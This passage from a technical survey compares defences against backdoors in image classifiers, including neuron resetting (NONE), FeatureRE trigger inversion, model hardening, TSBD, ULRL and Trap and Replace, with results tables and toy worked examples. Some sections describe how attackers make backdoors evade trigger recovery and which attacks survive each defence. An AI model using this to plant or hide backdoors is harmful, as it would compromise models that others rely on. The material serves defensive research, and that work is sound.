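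McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, count a neuron as linearised if it is positive on more than 90% of inputs, close to NONE's 95% threshold. They also found that methods which strongly suppress dormant neurons tended to have more linearised neurons at first. If that carries over to image classifiers, resetting could create some of the neurons that NONE would flag in its next round.

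Their main argument is against resetting neurons all at once. They periodically pull each neuron a little towards fresh random values,

W ← (1 − r)W + rξ,

where ξ is a new random draw and r is larger for neurons with small gradients. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose floor changed friction every 20 million steps. Over 15 runs of 400 million steps each, theirs was the only method whose performance never collapsed. Two full-reset methods also escaped collapse under a looser definition, so the ranking depends partly on the threshold.

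No backdoor defence in this comparison uses partial resets, which would be slow. At their default maximum of r = 0.015, half of a neuron's old weights would remain after 46 partial resets. They could still work if the defender had already removed the triggered images, since nothing would then reinforce the trigger between resets.

The interventions also differ greatly in size. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, introduced continual backpropagation, which resets only the least useful neurons and zeroes their outgoing weights. In an 18-layer residual network trained on a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, they reset 0.001% of each layer's neurons per step, or about one neuron every 200 steps in a layer of 512. NONE resets 15 neurons in such a layer at once, while continual backpropagation would take about 3,000 steps to reset that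 many.

Even these gentle resets don't always help. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally did no better than the unmodified method on simulated robots. *DrM* (2023) found that resetting non-dormant neurons as well gave better results, perhaps because the disturbance made agents explore more. Sokar and colleagues' work might suggest the opposite. An image classifier has no use for exploration, and it has little need for restored plasticity. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time. NONE's resets therefore probably have drawbacks but no benefit beyond their effect on the backdoor.

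A better measure of a neuron's usefulness could lower that cost. *PRIME* (2026) found neurons with outputs near zero that still had large gradients. Training was still changing these neurons, and a rule based on activity alone would discard that progress. NONE could use the same check, since a flagged neuron with a large gradient on images that passed the filter is probably still contributing to the ordinary task.

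### Why 3%, and why five epochs

Wang and colleagues varied the resetting fraction from 0.5% to 15% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and the 3×3 patch. Final clean accuracy fell as the fraction rose, which they attribute to losing good features along with the backdoor. ASR stopped falling once the fraction reached about 3%, so resetting more than that only reduced accuracy. The smallest settings are hard to interpret because of rounding. ResNet18's early layers have 64 filters, and 0.5% of 64 is a third of a filter, so the defender resets either no filters or one, which is about three times the intended share.

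They also tried learning rates from 0.01 to 0.00001 for the training after a reset. Except at 0.01, higher rates converged faster but ended with lower clean accuracy. The lowest rate eventually gave the lowest ASR, but they chose 0.001 as the best for both measures, which makes sense only if they were judging the early part of the curves. In plain gradient descent, a weight can move no further than the learning rate times the number of steps times the average gradient. The first two multiply to about 2 for five epochs at 0.001 but only 0.02 at 0.00001, so at the lowest rate a reset neuron would hardly leave its random starting point in that time.

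The researchers stopped after five epochs, when ASR levelled off. A real defender can't do this, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. The defender has to assume that 3%, 0.001 and five epochs carry over from this one combination of dataset, network and patch. The ImageNet-10 losses suggest that five epochs does not.

There is no proof that NONE converges. If the defender resets neurons once and then trains on a fixed set of images, the second stage is ordinary training from an unusual starting point, and the usual theory applies to it as far as it applies to any deep network. Repeated resets are different. Suppose each reset costs J points of accuracy and the training between resets leaves a fraction c of the gap. The gap just before each reset then settles at

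cJ / (1 − c).

If each reset lowers accuracy by five points and each epoch of training closes half the remaining gap, a network reset after every epoch settles at five points below its full accuracy just before each reset, compared with 0.16 points if it is reset after every fifth epoch.

The filter has no natural stopping point either, because the published algorithm never returns an image to the training set. If each round wrongly dropped 0.5% of the remaining clean images, about 39% of the original clean images would be gone after 100 rounds.

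### Running time

NONE adds little to training time. It took 8.6% longer than ordinary training in the timing test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, compared with 10.3% longer for ABL and 53.9% for activation clustering. DBD took 18,988 seconds, more than six times as long as ordinary training. NONE added 10.2% with ResNet34 and 9.7% with Wide-ResNet-16. On 200 ImageNet classes, it increased training time by 13.9%, from 23.8 to 27.1 hours.

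These percentages are relative to a full training run, which was 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. A ten-epoch run would take well over 50% longer.

The splitting step may explain why the overhead is higher on ImageNet. As printed, the algorithm recalculates both groups' means and standard deviations for every possible cut, so doubling the number of images quadruples the work. Sorting the values once and keeping running totals would avoid nearly all of this recalculation.

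### Separating the resets from the filter

NONE drops images, resets neurons and trains for longer, and Wang and colleagues apparently never tested these parts separately. Their test of resetting fractions starts at 0.5%, so it doesn't show what filtering achieves without any resets. They also varied the number of neurons used for filtering from one per layer to all of them, but never turned the filter off.

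A fuller experiment would start every run from the same backdoored network and train each for the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

| Run | Images dropped | Neurons reset | What it would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra training | None | None | The effect of training for longer |
| Filter only | Flagged | None | Whether clean training erases the backdoor |
| Reset only | None | Flagged | Whether the remaining triggered images restore it |
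| Full NONE | Flagged | Flagged | The combined effect |
| Random reset | Flagged | A random 3% of each layer | Whether the choice of neurons matters |
| Perfect filter | All triggered images | Flagged | How much the filter's mistakes matter |

Neither filtering alone nor resetting alone is likely to work, because a backdoor can remain after its poisoned data is removed and a reset neuron can relearn the trigger. The random reset is the most informative run. If it removed the backdoor as effectively as full NONE, the benefit would come from disturbing the network and retraining it, and the linearity theory would explain little of it.

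Repeating the runs on unpoisoned data would show how much of the 2.09-point loss comes from dropped images and how much from resets. Each run needs several random starts because Yang's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 varied by about 0.4 points. If that is a standard deviation, reliably detecting a half-point difference takes about ten starts per run.

### Hardening the decision boundary instead

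Instead of resetting neurons, a defender can use model hardening, which trains the network to ignore trigger-like patterns. *Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu and colleagues) explains why the simple version of this converges badly. A trigger pattern changes an image far more than the small perturbations used in ordinary adversarial training, so each correction moves the boundary between two classes a long way. Correcting the boundary in one direction can undo the correction in the other, so the boundary oscillates.

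The running time also grows with the square of the number of classes, because any pair of classes can have its own trigger. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs, GTSRB has 903 and a 200-class dataset has 19,900. NONE's published rule doesn't depend on the number of classes. Its confidence-based version would need at most one pass per label.

Tao and colleagues reduce the oscillation by training both directions of a pair together, and save time by choosing the most promising pair at each step. Their method, MOTH, ran nine times faster than it did without this scheduling and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1% on average. In tests on finished models with planted backdoors, it cut ASR from almost 100% to 1% on average, using 5% of the original training data. They limited their main tests to fixed patterns such as patches.

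That accuracy loss is no worse than NONE's, so hardening is a serious alternative for datasets with few classes. Hardening also suits natural backdoors better in principle, because resetting leaves their source in the training images. For datasets with hundreds of classes, NONE is likely to take much less time.

### Signs of trouble

A defender who runs NONE should set aside some training images and track accuracy on them, but this can overstate the loss in clean accuracy. Some of the held-out images may be poisoned, and a network without the backdoor is marked wrong when it doesn't predict their false labels. Suppose 5% of the held-out images carry a trigger, and NONE lowers clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.6% and ASR from 100% to 1%. Measured accuracy falls from 94.4% to 89.0%, although the real loss is half a point. Filtering the held-out images in the same way as the training images removes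 most of this effect.

Accuracy normally dips right after a reset and should then recover quickly. If it is still rising after five epochs, the defender should keep training. If it levels off well below its earlier value, the likely causes are too large a resetting fraction or a filter that has removed useful images. Counting the dropped images by class helps distinguish these causes, because a filter that misclassifies clean airplane images as triggered will have emptied that class.

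If the defender runs more than one round, it is worth checking whether the same neurons are selected again. Two random choices of 15 neurons from a layer of 512 would share fewer than one on average, so an overlap of five or ten is not due to chance. The neurons may have relearned the trigger from images that the filter missed, or the defender may have left the batch-norm shift in place. Repeating the round with β and γ also reset should distinguish these two explanations.

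Continual backpropagation avoids resetting a neuron again immediately by exempting new neurons for a while, which *CBPNet* (2025) calls a "grace period". Dohare and colleagues used 1,000 steps in their CIFAR-100 experiment. A security defence shouldn't use the same exemption without checking the activations first, because a neuron that quickly becomes suspicious again may be relearning the backdoor.

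## Searching for the hyperplane inside a finished model

Someone who has only the finished model can't run NONE, but can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, which is called trigger recovery or trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, an early method, adjusts a mask and pixel values for each label until pasting them onto clean images makes the model predict that label. It penalizes large masks. A label that needs an unusually small mask is probably the target of a backdoor.

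This works only when the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so it fails on warps, photo filters and the input-aware attack. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces FeatureRE, which searches for a hyperplane in the network's internal features. FeatureRE shares several authors with NONE.

### A hyperplane made of features

FeatureRE splits the network at the last convolutional layer. A is everything up to that layer, B is the rest, and a = A(x) is the list of features that A computes from an image x. The set it looks for is

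H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}.

This is the equation from the input-space theorem, with features in place of pixels. A ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has 8,192 features at this point, and the mask m may cover up to 5% of them, so the trigger fixes at most about 410 values and leaves the rest free.

No theorem guarantees that such a set exists. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that a trigger that works on any image must work regardless of the image's other features, so the features that carry it should be independent of the rest. They checked this on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with six attacks: BadNets, the label-consistent attack, a photo filter, WaNet, SIG and the input-aware attack. For each attack, they picked the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the backdoor and plotted the overall size of their activations as height above two axes that summarise the clean data. In all six plots, most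 triggered images had nearly the same height, while clean images did not.

The plots are weaker evidence of flatness than they look. The height is the Euclidean length of a list of activations, and very different lists can have the same length, such as (3, 4) and (5, 0). Equal heights would fit a sphere as well as a flat set. The neurons were also chosen by ranking them on triggered images, so some separation was to be expected.

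### The search, step by step

1. Choose a source class and a target label, and take some clean images of the source class.
2. Pass the images through a trigger function F, an image-to-image neural network that can learn warps and filters as well as patches.
3. Compute the features of the altered images and average them. The masked part of this average is t.
4. Take the features of the clean images, overwrite the masked ones with t, and let B classify the result.
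5. Adjust F to make the target label more likely, then adjust m, and repeat for up to 400 epochs.
6. Declare a backdoor if the overwritten features produce the target label more than 80% of the time.
7. Move on to the next pair of classes.

In symbols, the search minimises L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y_t) over F and m, where L is the classification loss and y_t the target label. It has three constraints:

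- The mean squared difference between F(x) and x must be at most 0.15, so that the altered image still resembles the original.
- The standard deviation of the masked features across altered images must be at most 0.25, which keeps those images close to H.
- The mask must cover at most 5% of the features.

The algorithm adds a penalty to the loss whenever the search breaks a constraint. The constraints' exact limits have little effect on detection, which stayed at 90% or better when Wang, Mei and colleagues varied each limit.

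FeatureRE's default limit on image change applies to normalised pixels. On CIFAR-10, it allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255 if spread over the whole image. A patch that shifts the pixels it covers by half the brightness range has an error of about 0.05 if it is 3×3, 0.15 if it is 5×5, and 2.4 if it is 20×20. The large patches that defeated NONE would therefore also be hard to reconstruct under this limit, unless a fainter pattern activates the same neurons.

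Step 6 tests only the overwritten features, not whether the altered images themselves get the target label. Ordinary networks also have features that favour "airplane", so a network with no backdoor could pass the test if enough of them were overwritten. The limits on the mask and the image make this less likely. FeatureRE also adds a separate check, taken from other work, to distinguish planted triggers from adversarial patterns that fool ordinary networks.

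### Flipping three neurons

FeatureRE repairs the model by changing it to B(Flip(A(x))), where Flip reverses the sign of each feature aᵢ in the mask and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a network has three features and two labels, with scores

airplane = a₁ + 2a₃ and cat = a₂.

The third feature, a₃, carries the backdoor, and the trigger is a warp. The search alters three cat pictures and gets a₃ values of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Their standard deviation is 0.08, well within the limit, so m = (0, 0, 1), t = (0, 0, 3) and H is the plane a₃ = 3. Overwriting a₃ in a clean cat's features, (0.5, 2, 0.1), gives (0.5, 2, 3). The model then scores airplane at 6.5 and cat at 2, so the recovered trigger works.

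| Image | Features | Airplane and cat scores | Scores after the flip | Label after the flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean cat | (0.5, 2, 0.1) | 0.7, 2 | 0.3, 2 | Cat |
| Warped cat | (0.6, 1.9, 3) | 6.6, 1.9 | −5.4, 1.9 | Cat |
| Clean airplane | (2, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.4, 0.3 | 1.6, 0.3 | Airplane |
| Warped airplane | (2, 0.3, 3) | 8, 0.3 | −4, 0.3 | Cat |

The repair needs no retraining because clean images hardly use the flipped feature, and reversing its sign barely changes their scores. Unlike a reset, the flip leaves all the weights unchanged, so the network has nothing to relearn. If clean airplanes instead had a value of 1.5 for the third feature, the flip would lower their score from 5 to −1 and the network would misclassify them.

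Setting the feature to zero would classify all four images correctly, including the warped airplane that flipping turns into a cat. The usual results don't show that error, because warped airplanes count towards neither ASR nor clean accuracy. Flipping has an advantage when the mask is incomplete. If two equally strong features carried the trigger and the mask caught only one, zeroing that feature would leave half of the push towards "airplane", while flipping it would cancel the push from the other feature.

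### Results in the original tests

Wang, Mei and colleagues gave the defender ten clean images per class and tested FeatureRE on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. Detection accuracy averaged 93% across six combinations of dataset and attack, ranging from 90% for WaNet on MNIST and GTSRB to 98% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Four earlier recovery methods averaged 17 to 35 percentage points lower, mostly because they missed warps, filters and input-aware triggers.

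On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE flagged 75 of 80 backdoored models and one of 20 clean ones. Most downloaded models are presumably clean, and if one in 100 had a backdoor, these rates would produce about five false alarms for every real detection.

Repair lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) over five tests from 96.76% to 0.26%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.18 points on average and by 0.60 at most. NAD left a mean ASR of 40.14% and reduced accuracy far more, but it had to retrain the network on the same ten images per class, which is very little data for retraining. In further tests, flipping left an ASR of 1.15% for a label-specific patch, 1.22% for SIG and 2.62% for the label-consistent attack. A 1% mask was too small for WaNet, and 57.75% of attacks still succeeded.

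An appendix refers to a repair result for BadNets with one target class, but the table it cites has no such result. The omission is unfortunate because this attack is the simplest and proved the hardest to repair in later tests.

They also tested an attacker who controls training and mixes the backdoor's features with ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The mixing also reduced the model's clean accuracy to 87.36%, compared with 94.34% otherwise. A customer might notice this seven-point loss, but only if they had a similar model for comparison.

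### Two independent retests

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) have since rerun FeatureRE to compare it with their own methods. The table shows the ASR that remains after flipping, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Bpp is an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image.

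| Attack | Wang, Mei and colleagues | Xu, Huang and colleagues | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaNet | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Input-aware | 0.38% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| Label-consistent | 2.62% | 10.49% | – |
| BadNets | – | 35.42% | 99.79% |
| Blend | – | 40.50% | 39.28% |
| Bpp | – | 100% | 98.13% |

All three groups agree closely on WaNet and the input-aware attack, and both retests found that the repair fails on BadNets, Blend and Bpp. On GTSRB, Xu, Huang and colleagues measured 100% for both BadNets and Blend. Each retest comes from a group with a competing defence, but the fact that two separate groups found the same pattern is fairly strong evidence.

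FeatureRE's results are almost the reverse of NONE's, which removed ordinary patches but not WaNet in an independent rerun. FeatureRE's more general theory is not a good reason to choose it for a defender mainly worried about small patches.

FeatureRE's successes on WaNet and the input-aware attack are also somewhat less impressive because these backdoors are easy to remove. When Xu, Liu and colleagues simply retrained the backdoored networks on clean images equal to 5% of the training set, ASR fell to 1.10% for WaNet and 0.46% for the input-aware attack, but only to 87.81% for BadNets. FeatureRE does, however, achieve its results with less data and no retraining.

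They attribute the failures to how prominent the backdoor is among the features. To measure this, they trained a mask to separate ordinary features from backdoor features and had the network classify clean images using only the backdoor features. The loss was 0.26 for BadNets and 0.20 for Blend, compared with 2.25 to 2.80 for WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp, so the BadNets and Blend backdoors were much less prominent. This explanation fits every row of the table except Bpp, which had the highest loss but still survived the flip.

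Detection was also worse than in the original paper. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the default settings did not work even for BadNets, so they loosened the constraints. Detection accuracy then averaged 72.5% over three networks, against 60.56% for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse was nearly always right about BadNets and Blend but missed every model with an input-aware backdoor, so running both methods would make sense.

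Xu, Huang and colleagues found that FeatureRE identified the target label in only 18% of their WaNet trials, when guessing would give 10%, although flipping removed that backdoor almost completely. They don't explain the mismatch. A likely reason is that they fed the altered images to the network and noted the most common label, whereas FeatureRE's own test uses overwritten features. The mask can be right even if the altered images don't activate the trigger. If that is what happened, the recovered images are a poor guide to what the attacker used.

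### One hyperplane for each pair of classes

The search learns one trigger function and one mask for each pair of source and target classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs and a 200-class dataset has 39,800, so FeatureRE uses a scheduler that concentrates on the most promising labels. Wang, Mei and colleagues found that the search with this scheduler took 531 seconds for CIFAR-10 and about two and a half hours for 200 ImageNet classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimated that the ImageNet search would take more than 400 hours. They multiplied the time for one class by 200, which probably explains most of the difference.

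Against a label-specific attack, the defender has to find and flip a mask for every target. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran the repair for only one target label against three such attacks, and ASR stayed between 83.87% and 91.96%. This shows that a single search is not enough, but it is little evidence of how well a full scan would work. A full scan might reduce clean accuracy by much more than 0.18 points, because ten separate masks of 5% could flip up to half of the features.

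Two triggers with the same target are harder still, because the search for that pair produces only one mask and the other trigger may depend on different features. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of trigger recovery in general. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, funded FeatureRE. A cautious defender would run the search again on the repaired model.

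### Why recovery works, and when it might not

Reese and colleagues call trigger recovery arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection contests. In *Gradient Shaping* (2023), Zhu, Tang and colleagues argue that this success depends on how attackers currently plant backdoors. Recovery methods start from a random pattern and repeatedly adjust it to make the target label more likely. They can find the trigger only if patterns some distance from it already make that label more likely.

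Today's backdoors usually meet this condition because networks learn to respond to rough versions of the trigger as well as exact ones. Zhu and colleagues measured how much they could alter each of ten triggers before it stopped working. Neural Cleanse more easily detected backdoors that tolerated more alteration, and this tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in the method's accuracy.

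An attacker doesn't need that tolerance. Zhu and colleagues showed that poisoning data alone can make a backdoor respond to a much narrower range of patterns. Four recovery methods did considerably worse against such backdoors, often little better than chance. The closer a backdoor comes to the precise one in the input-space theorem, which responds only to its exact trigger, the harder it is for a gradient-based search to find.

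All four methods search for patterns of pixels, and the study did not include FeatureRE. FeatureRE also follows gradients, so the argument should apply to it in principle, but its search through features might be more or less sensitive. If an attacker makes a backdoor more fragile than the network's ordinary predictions, a defender can disable the trigger by adding slight noise to every input, without changing the labels of clean images. *Gradient Shaping* acknowledges this defence but reports that attackers can easily keep the backdoor robust enough to survive it.

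### Replies from the defence side

*UNICORN* (2023), a successor from the same group, searches more broadly, looking for triggers in pixels, signals, features and numerical transformations. The triggers it recovered worked more than 93% of the time on average for each type. In the later retests, though, it found the target of input-aware attacks only 18% of the time, and with its default settings it flagged every model as backdoored, including clean ones.

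Because the defender has clean images but no triggered ones, Xu, Huang and colleagues first learn which features are enough to classify clean images and treat the rest as suspect. This avoids scanning every class and took about a minute on CIFAR-10. After they retrained the model to ignore the recovered triggers, ASR was below 10% in all 16 of their tests. But Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the mask used to select the clean features tends to select every feature, leaving none as suspect. The original version detected none of their 20 Blend models, but with a penalty on mask size, it detected all 20. Their own method, BAN, also disturbs the weights to activate the backdoor, and it detected 97.22% of models correctly.

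Finding the right label may matter more than recovering the trigger accurately. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that once the target is known, retraining can bring ASR below 30% even with random images in place of the trigger, though closer reconstructions give better repairs. But the label is not always easy to find. *InverTune* (2025) recovers triggers from models that match images with text, then adjusts the activations that respond to them. *GARD* (2026) tested this method on a backdoor with the target "banana". The method identified the target correctly when the trigger was a local patch, but chose "screen" when the trigger covered the whole image. *REFINE* (2025) argues that defenders should stop depending on recovered triggers, since a poor reconstruction can damage ordinary features and leave the real trigger almost untouched.

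## Resetting neurons in a finished model with a few clean images

A defender who can't recover the trigger can still look for the neurons that respond to it. Two methods from 2024, TSBD and ULRL, do this with a finished model and a few hundred or a few thousand clean images. Both start by making the model worse to see which weights change most.

### Unlearning clean images to find the backdoor

Unlearning changes a network's weights to raise the loss, so the network gets more and more images wrong. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, had backdoored networks unlearn clean images and, separately, triggered ones. For the four attacks they plotted, the neurons that changed a lot in one case also tended to change a lot in the other. A defender can therefore rank neurons by how suspicious they are without any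 triggered images.

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, offer a plausible reason why unlearning clean images heavily changes the connections behind a backdoor. If the backdoor's target is "airplane", strengthening those connections is an easy way to make the network misclassify clean images of cats and dogs.

Lin and colleagues built TSBD (Two-Stage Backdoor Defense) on this ranking. With their default settings, the defender does the following:

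1. Unlearn the clean images until accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.
2. For each neuron, add up the absolute changes in its weights.
3. Select the 15% of neurons with the largest totals.
4. Pool the weights of those neurons and pick the 70% that changed most.
5. Return to the original network and set the picked weights to zero.
6. Fine-tune on the clean images for 20 epochs, with a penalty on large gradients.

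If neurons have similar numbers of weights, this zeroes about a tenth of the network's weights. Pooling in step 4 affects which weights are reset. Suppose neuron A's four weights changed by 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and neuron B's by 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Resetting the most-changed half of the pooled weights zeroes those that changed by 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, three of which belong to A. Resetting the most-changed half of each neuron's weights would instead spare A's 0.4 and zero B's 0.2.

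Lin and colleagues tested this by resetting more and more neurons until ASR was at most 0.05%. For BadNets, clean accuracy at that point was 80.94% with pooling, 68.20% with a fixed share of each neuron and 69.53% with whole neurons. NONE resets whole neurons, so it may destroy more than necessary.

The loss in step 6 is L + λ‖∇L‖, where L is the ordinary loss and ∇L its gradient. The exact update is slow to compute, so Lin and colleagues approximate it by

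(1 − α)∇L(θ) + α∇L(θ + r∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖),

with α = 0.7 and r = 0.05. The second term is the gradient a short way uphill from the current weights θ. Mixing it in steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. They chose the penalty because neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients than those in clean networks. It is a blunt tool, because the gradients come from clean images and can't show which weights serve the trigger.

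### Why clean training can bring the backdoor back

A small invented network shows how training on clean images alone can restore a backdoor. Let the airplane score be w·a₁ and the cat score a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are features from earlier layers. A clean airplane has features (1, 0.2), and a clean cat has (0.1, 1). The trigger raises the cat's first feature to 3.

| Weight w | Clean airplane: airplane and cat scores | Triggered cat: airplane and cat scores |
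| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (backdoored) | 1, 0.2 (airplane) | 3, 1 (airplane) |
| 0 (just reset) | 0, 0.2 (cat) | 0, 1 (cat) |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2 (airplane) | 0.9, 1 (cat) |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 (airplane) | 1.5, 1 (airplane) |

The reset disables the backdoor but also makes the network misclassify airplanes. Fine-tuning raises w again because the network needs a larger w to classify airplanes correctly. Both images get the right label while w is between 0.2 and 0.33, but the loss on clean airplanes keeps falling as w rises, so training pushes w past this safe range. The defender cannot tell from clean images when to stop.

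Real networks show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues tested four attacks: BadNets, Blend, LF (a faint trigger without fine detail) and SSBA (a different hidden pattern in each image). Straight after the reset, ASR was 0.00% for all four, but clean accuracy was only 81% to 83%. Plain fine-tuning brought accuracy back to about 91% but raised ASR to between 1.69% and 7.60%. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty restored accuracy equally well, with ASR between 1.37% and 2.64%.

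The backdoor can return far more strongly after pruning. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) pruned 20% of the neurons they suspected in a GTSRB network with a BadNets backdoor. ASR fell from 100% to 0.30%, then rose to 98.81% when they fine-tuned the network on clean images. If the pruned neurons stayed off, as they normally do, the backdoor must have returned through others. For LIRA on CIFAR-10, however, fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 87.60% after pruning to 26.02%.

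In the toy network, the reset doesn't remove the source of the backdoor, because earlier layers still turn the trigger into a very large a₁. Fine-tuning permanently removes the backdoor only if it changes those layers too. That may be why low learning rates did badly in Lin and colleagues' tests. Mean ASR over eight attacks was 2.18% at a rate of 0.01, 7.12% at 0.001 and 15.37% at 0.0001. At 0.1, clean accuracy dropped to 79.43%. In the NONE tests, a rate of 0.001 worked best, so settings don't carry over from one reset method to another.

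Fine-tuning without any reset sometimes works. In Lin and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning with 5% clean data left an attack success rate of 1.48% for BadNets but 96.11% for Blend. Even the BadNets result is unreliable, since much the same procedure failed in the BAN study.

### Resetting only the output layer

ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"), by Min and colleagues, resets far less of the network. They examine only the output layer, which has one neuron per class, so ten for CIFAR-10, each with 512 weights and a bias. The defender makes the network unlearn the clean images until its accuracy on them drops below 20%, then flags any output neuron whose weights changed much more than is typical. In their Blend example, the neuron for the target class scored 23.20 and one other scored 12.43, both above the threshold of 3.5. Resetting those two neurons replaces 1,026 of the network's roughly 11 million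 parameters with random weights and zero biases.

The whole network then trains on the clean images with the loss

L + α Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ,old),

where the sum runs over the reset neurons. The cosine is 1 if a neuron's new weights point the same way as its old ones, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For old weights (3, 4), for example, it is 1 at (6, 8), 0 at (4, −3) and −1 at (−3, −4). The penalty therefore pushes each reset neuron away from its old direction.

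If the features did not change, an airplane neuron with reversed weights would give airplanes low scores. Training therefore also has to change the features to classify airplanes correctly, and this change probably accounts for much of the drop in ASR. In the Blend example, ASR was still 28.09% after three epochs of relearning. It fell to 0.49% by the eighth, with a clean accuracy of 90.43%.

TSBD and ULRL can be compared more directly than most defences. Both papers used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, and took their attack settings from a public benchmark, BackdoorBench. The figures they report without a defence match to two decimal places for all eight attacks they share, so the networks are almost certainly the same. The table gives the results with 500 clean images, which is 1% of the training set.

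| Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, TSBD | Accuracy, ULRL | ASR, undefended | ASR, TSBD | ASR, ULRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 91.32% | 87.42% | 88.96% | 95.03% | 2.00% | 2.70% |
| Blend | 93.47% | 89.36% | 91.83% | 99.92% | 1.32% | 0.54% |
| Input-aware | 90.67% | 91.54% | 91.46% | 98.26% | 2.62% | 0.00% |
| LF | 93.19% | 89.58% | 91.55% | 99.28% | 8.41% | 0.24% |
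| SIG | 84.48% | 88.53% | 88.08% | 98.27% | 0.96% | 0.00% |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 89.24% | 90.69% | 97.86% | 1.71% | 0.66% |
| Trojan | 93.42% | 90.18% | 90.70% | 100.00% | 4.66% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | 91.25% | 91.19% | 91.54% | 89.73% | 1.24% | 0.06% |
| Mean | 91.34% | 89.63% | 90.60% | 97.29% | 2.87% | 0.53% |

ULRL is about one percentage point more accurate than TSBD on average, and its attack success rate (ASR) is lower for every attack except BadNets. With 5% clean data, TSBD improves to a mean accuracy of 91.70% and a mean ASR of 2.18%. Min and colleagues found that ULRL works best with 1% to 2% clean data and becomes less consistent at 5% or more, so the better method may depend on how many clean images the defender has.

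TSBD's 91.70% accuracy is above the undefended 91.34%, but with 5% clean data it lowered accuracy by 1.48 points on average for BadNets, Blend, LF, SSBA and Trojan. Accuracy rose for SIG, which alters only images of the target class. Altering 10% of CIFAR-10 means altering that entire class, so the network was never trained on an unaltered airplane. This probably explains its undefended accuracy of 84.48%, and a few clean airplanes recover most of the loss.

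ULRL is much weaker on VGG19-BN, another common network. Its mean ASR over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 was 12.66%, with 36.93% for SSBA and 25.72% for WaNet. TSBD averaged 5.06% over eight attacks on that network, but used five times as much clean data. Min and colleagues write that a higher learning rate removes several of the leftover backdoors, but a defender who has no triggered images can't tell when to raise it. Such a defender also can't tell how to set the penalty strength α, which Min and colleagues set to 0.7 for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.001 for the same network on the other three datasets.

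The 10% poisoning rate also makes both methods look more effective than they are. Lin and colleagues report that TSBD is less effective at 1%, possibly because the backdoor neurons' weights then change less during unlearning. Attackers can succeed with poisoning rates below 1%.

### Trapping the backdoor before resetting it

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, avoid the search for suspect neurons by arranging in advance where the backdoor will form. They split the network into a large stem and a small head, which consists of the last two convolutional layers and the output layer. During training on the poisoned data, an extra branch tries to rebuild each image from the stem's output. The loss is

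L_class + λ₁(‖x̂ − x‖ + λ₂TV(x̂)),

where x̂ is the rebuilt image and TV penalises roughness. To make rebuilding possible, the stem has to preserve what the picture shows, so it can't simply turn a triggered automobile into an airplane. The head has no such constraint and learns the shortcut. The defender then discards the extra branch, resets the whole head to random values and trains it on clean images while the stem stays frozen.

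Both parts are necessary. Replacing the head without the rebuilding task left an ASR of 99.99% for a nearly invisible trigger and 51.87% for a watermark. Adding the rebuilding task lowered these rates to 0.72% and 12.01%.

The size of the head matters as well, as four attacks on CIFAR-10 show.

| Layers replaced | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87.52–88.04% | 96.02–99.99% |
| 3 (default) | 79.97–84.01% | 0.74–12.66% |
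| 5 | 73.50–77.36% | 0.37–13.83% |

In the first row, replacing only the output layer achieved almost nothing, even though the rebuilding task had protected the stem. ULRL's success with a similar reset must therefore come largely from retraining the earlier layers.

Across ten attacks, Trap and Replace cut the attack success rate from about 98% to 4.75% and clean accuracy from about 89% to 82.93%. Wang, Hong and colleagues used 5% clean data and a 10% poisoning rate, as Lin and colleagues did for TSBD, but on a smaller network (WRN16-1), so the six-point accuracy loss isn't directly comparable with TSBD's. The method also needs the poisoned training set, as NONE does, in addition to clean images.

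### Resetting against pruning

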